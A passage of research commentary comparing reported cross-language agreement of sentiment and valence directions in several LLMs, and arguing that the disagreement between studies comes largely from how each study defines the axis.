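The results across languages appear to conflict. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared sentiment directions from single languages with one pooled from several languages. In Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.2, the reported cosines ranged from about 0.94 (Javanese in Qwen-3) to above 0.99. These values are high partly because the pooled direction includes the language it is compared with. But if the pooled direction is a plain average over five languages, even the lowest value implies a cosine of roughly 0.85 to 0.9 between Javanese and the others.

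*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) found much weaker agreement between languages: 0.47 for English and Spanish, 0.46 for Spanish and French, and 0.16 for English and French. Its axis is PC1 of the averages for only nine emotions, so it could easily shift between languages even if the model represents pleasant and unpleasant feelings the same way in each.

The direction of an axis can depend heavily on how the axis is defined. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), which also uses PC1 of nine emotion averages, reports that this axis is nearly perpendicular to directions made by contrasting two labels for the same concepts (average absolute cosine 0.038). Extracting both a fixed contrast and PC1 from the same translated stories would show how much of the disagreement between languages comes from the choice of axis.
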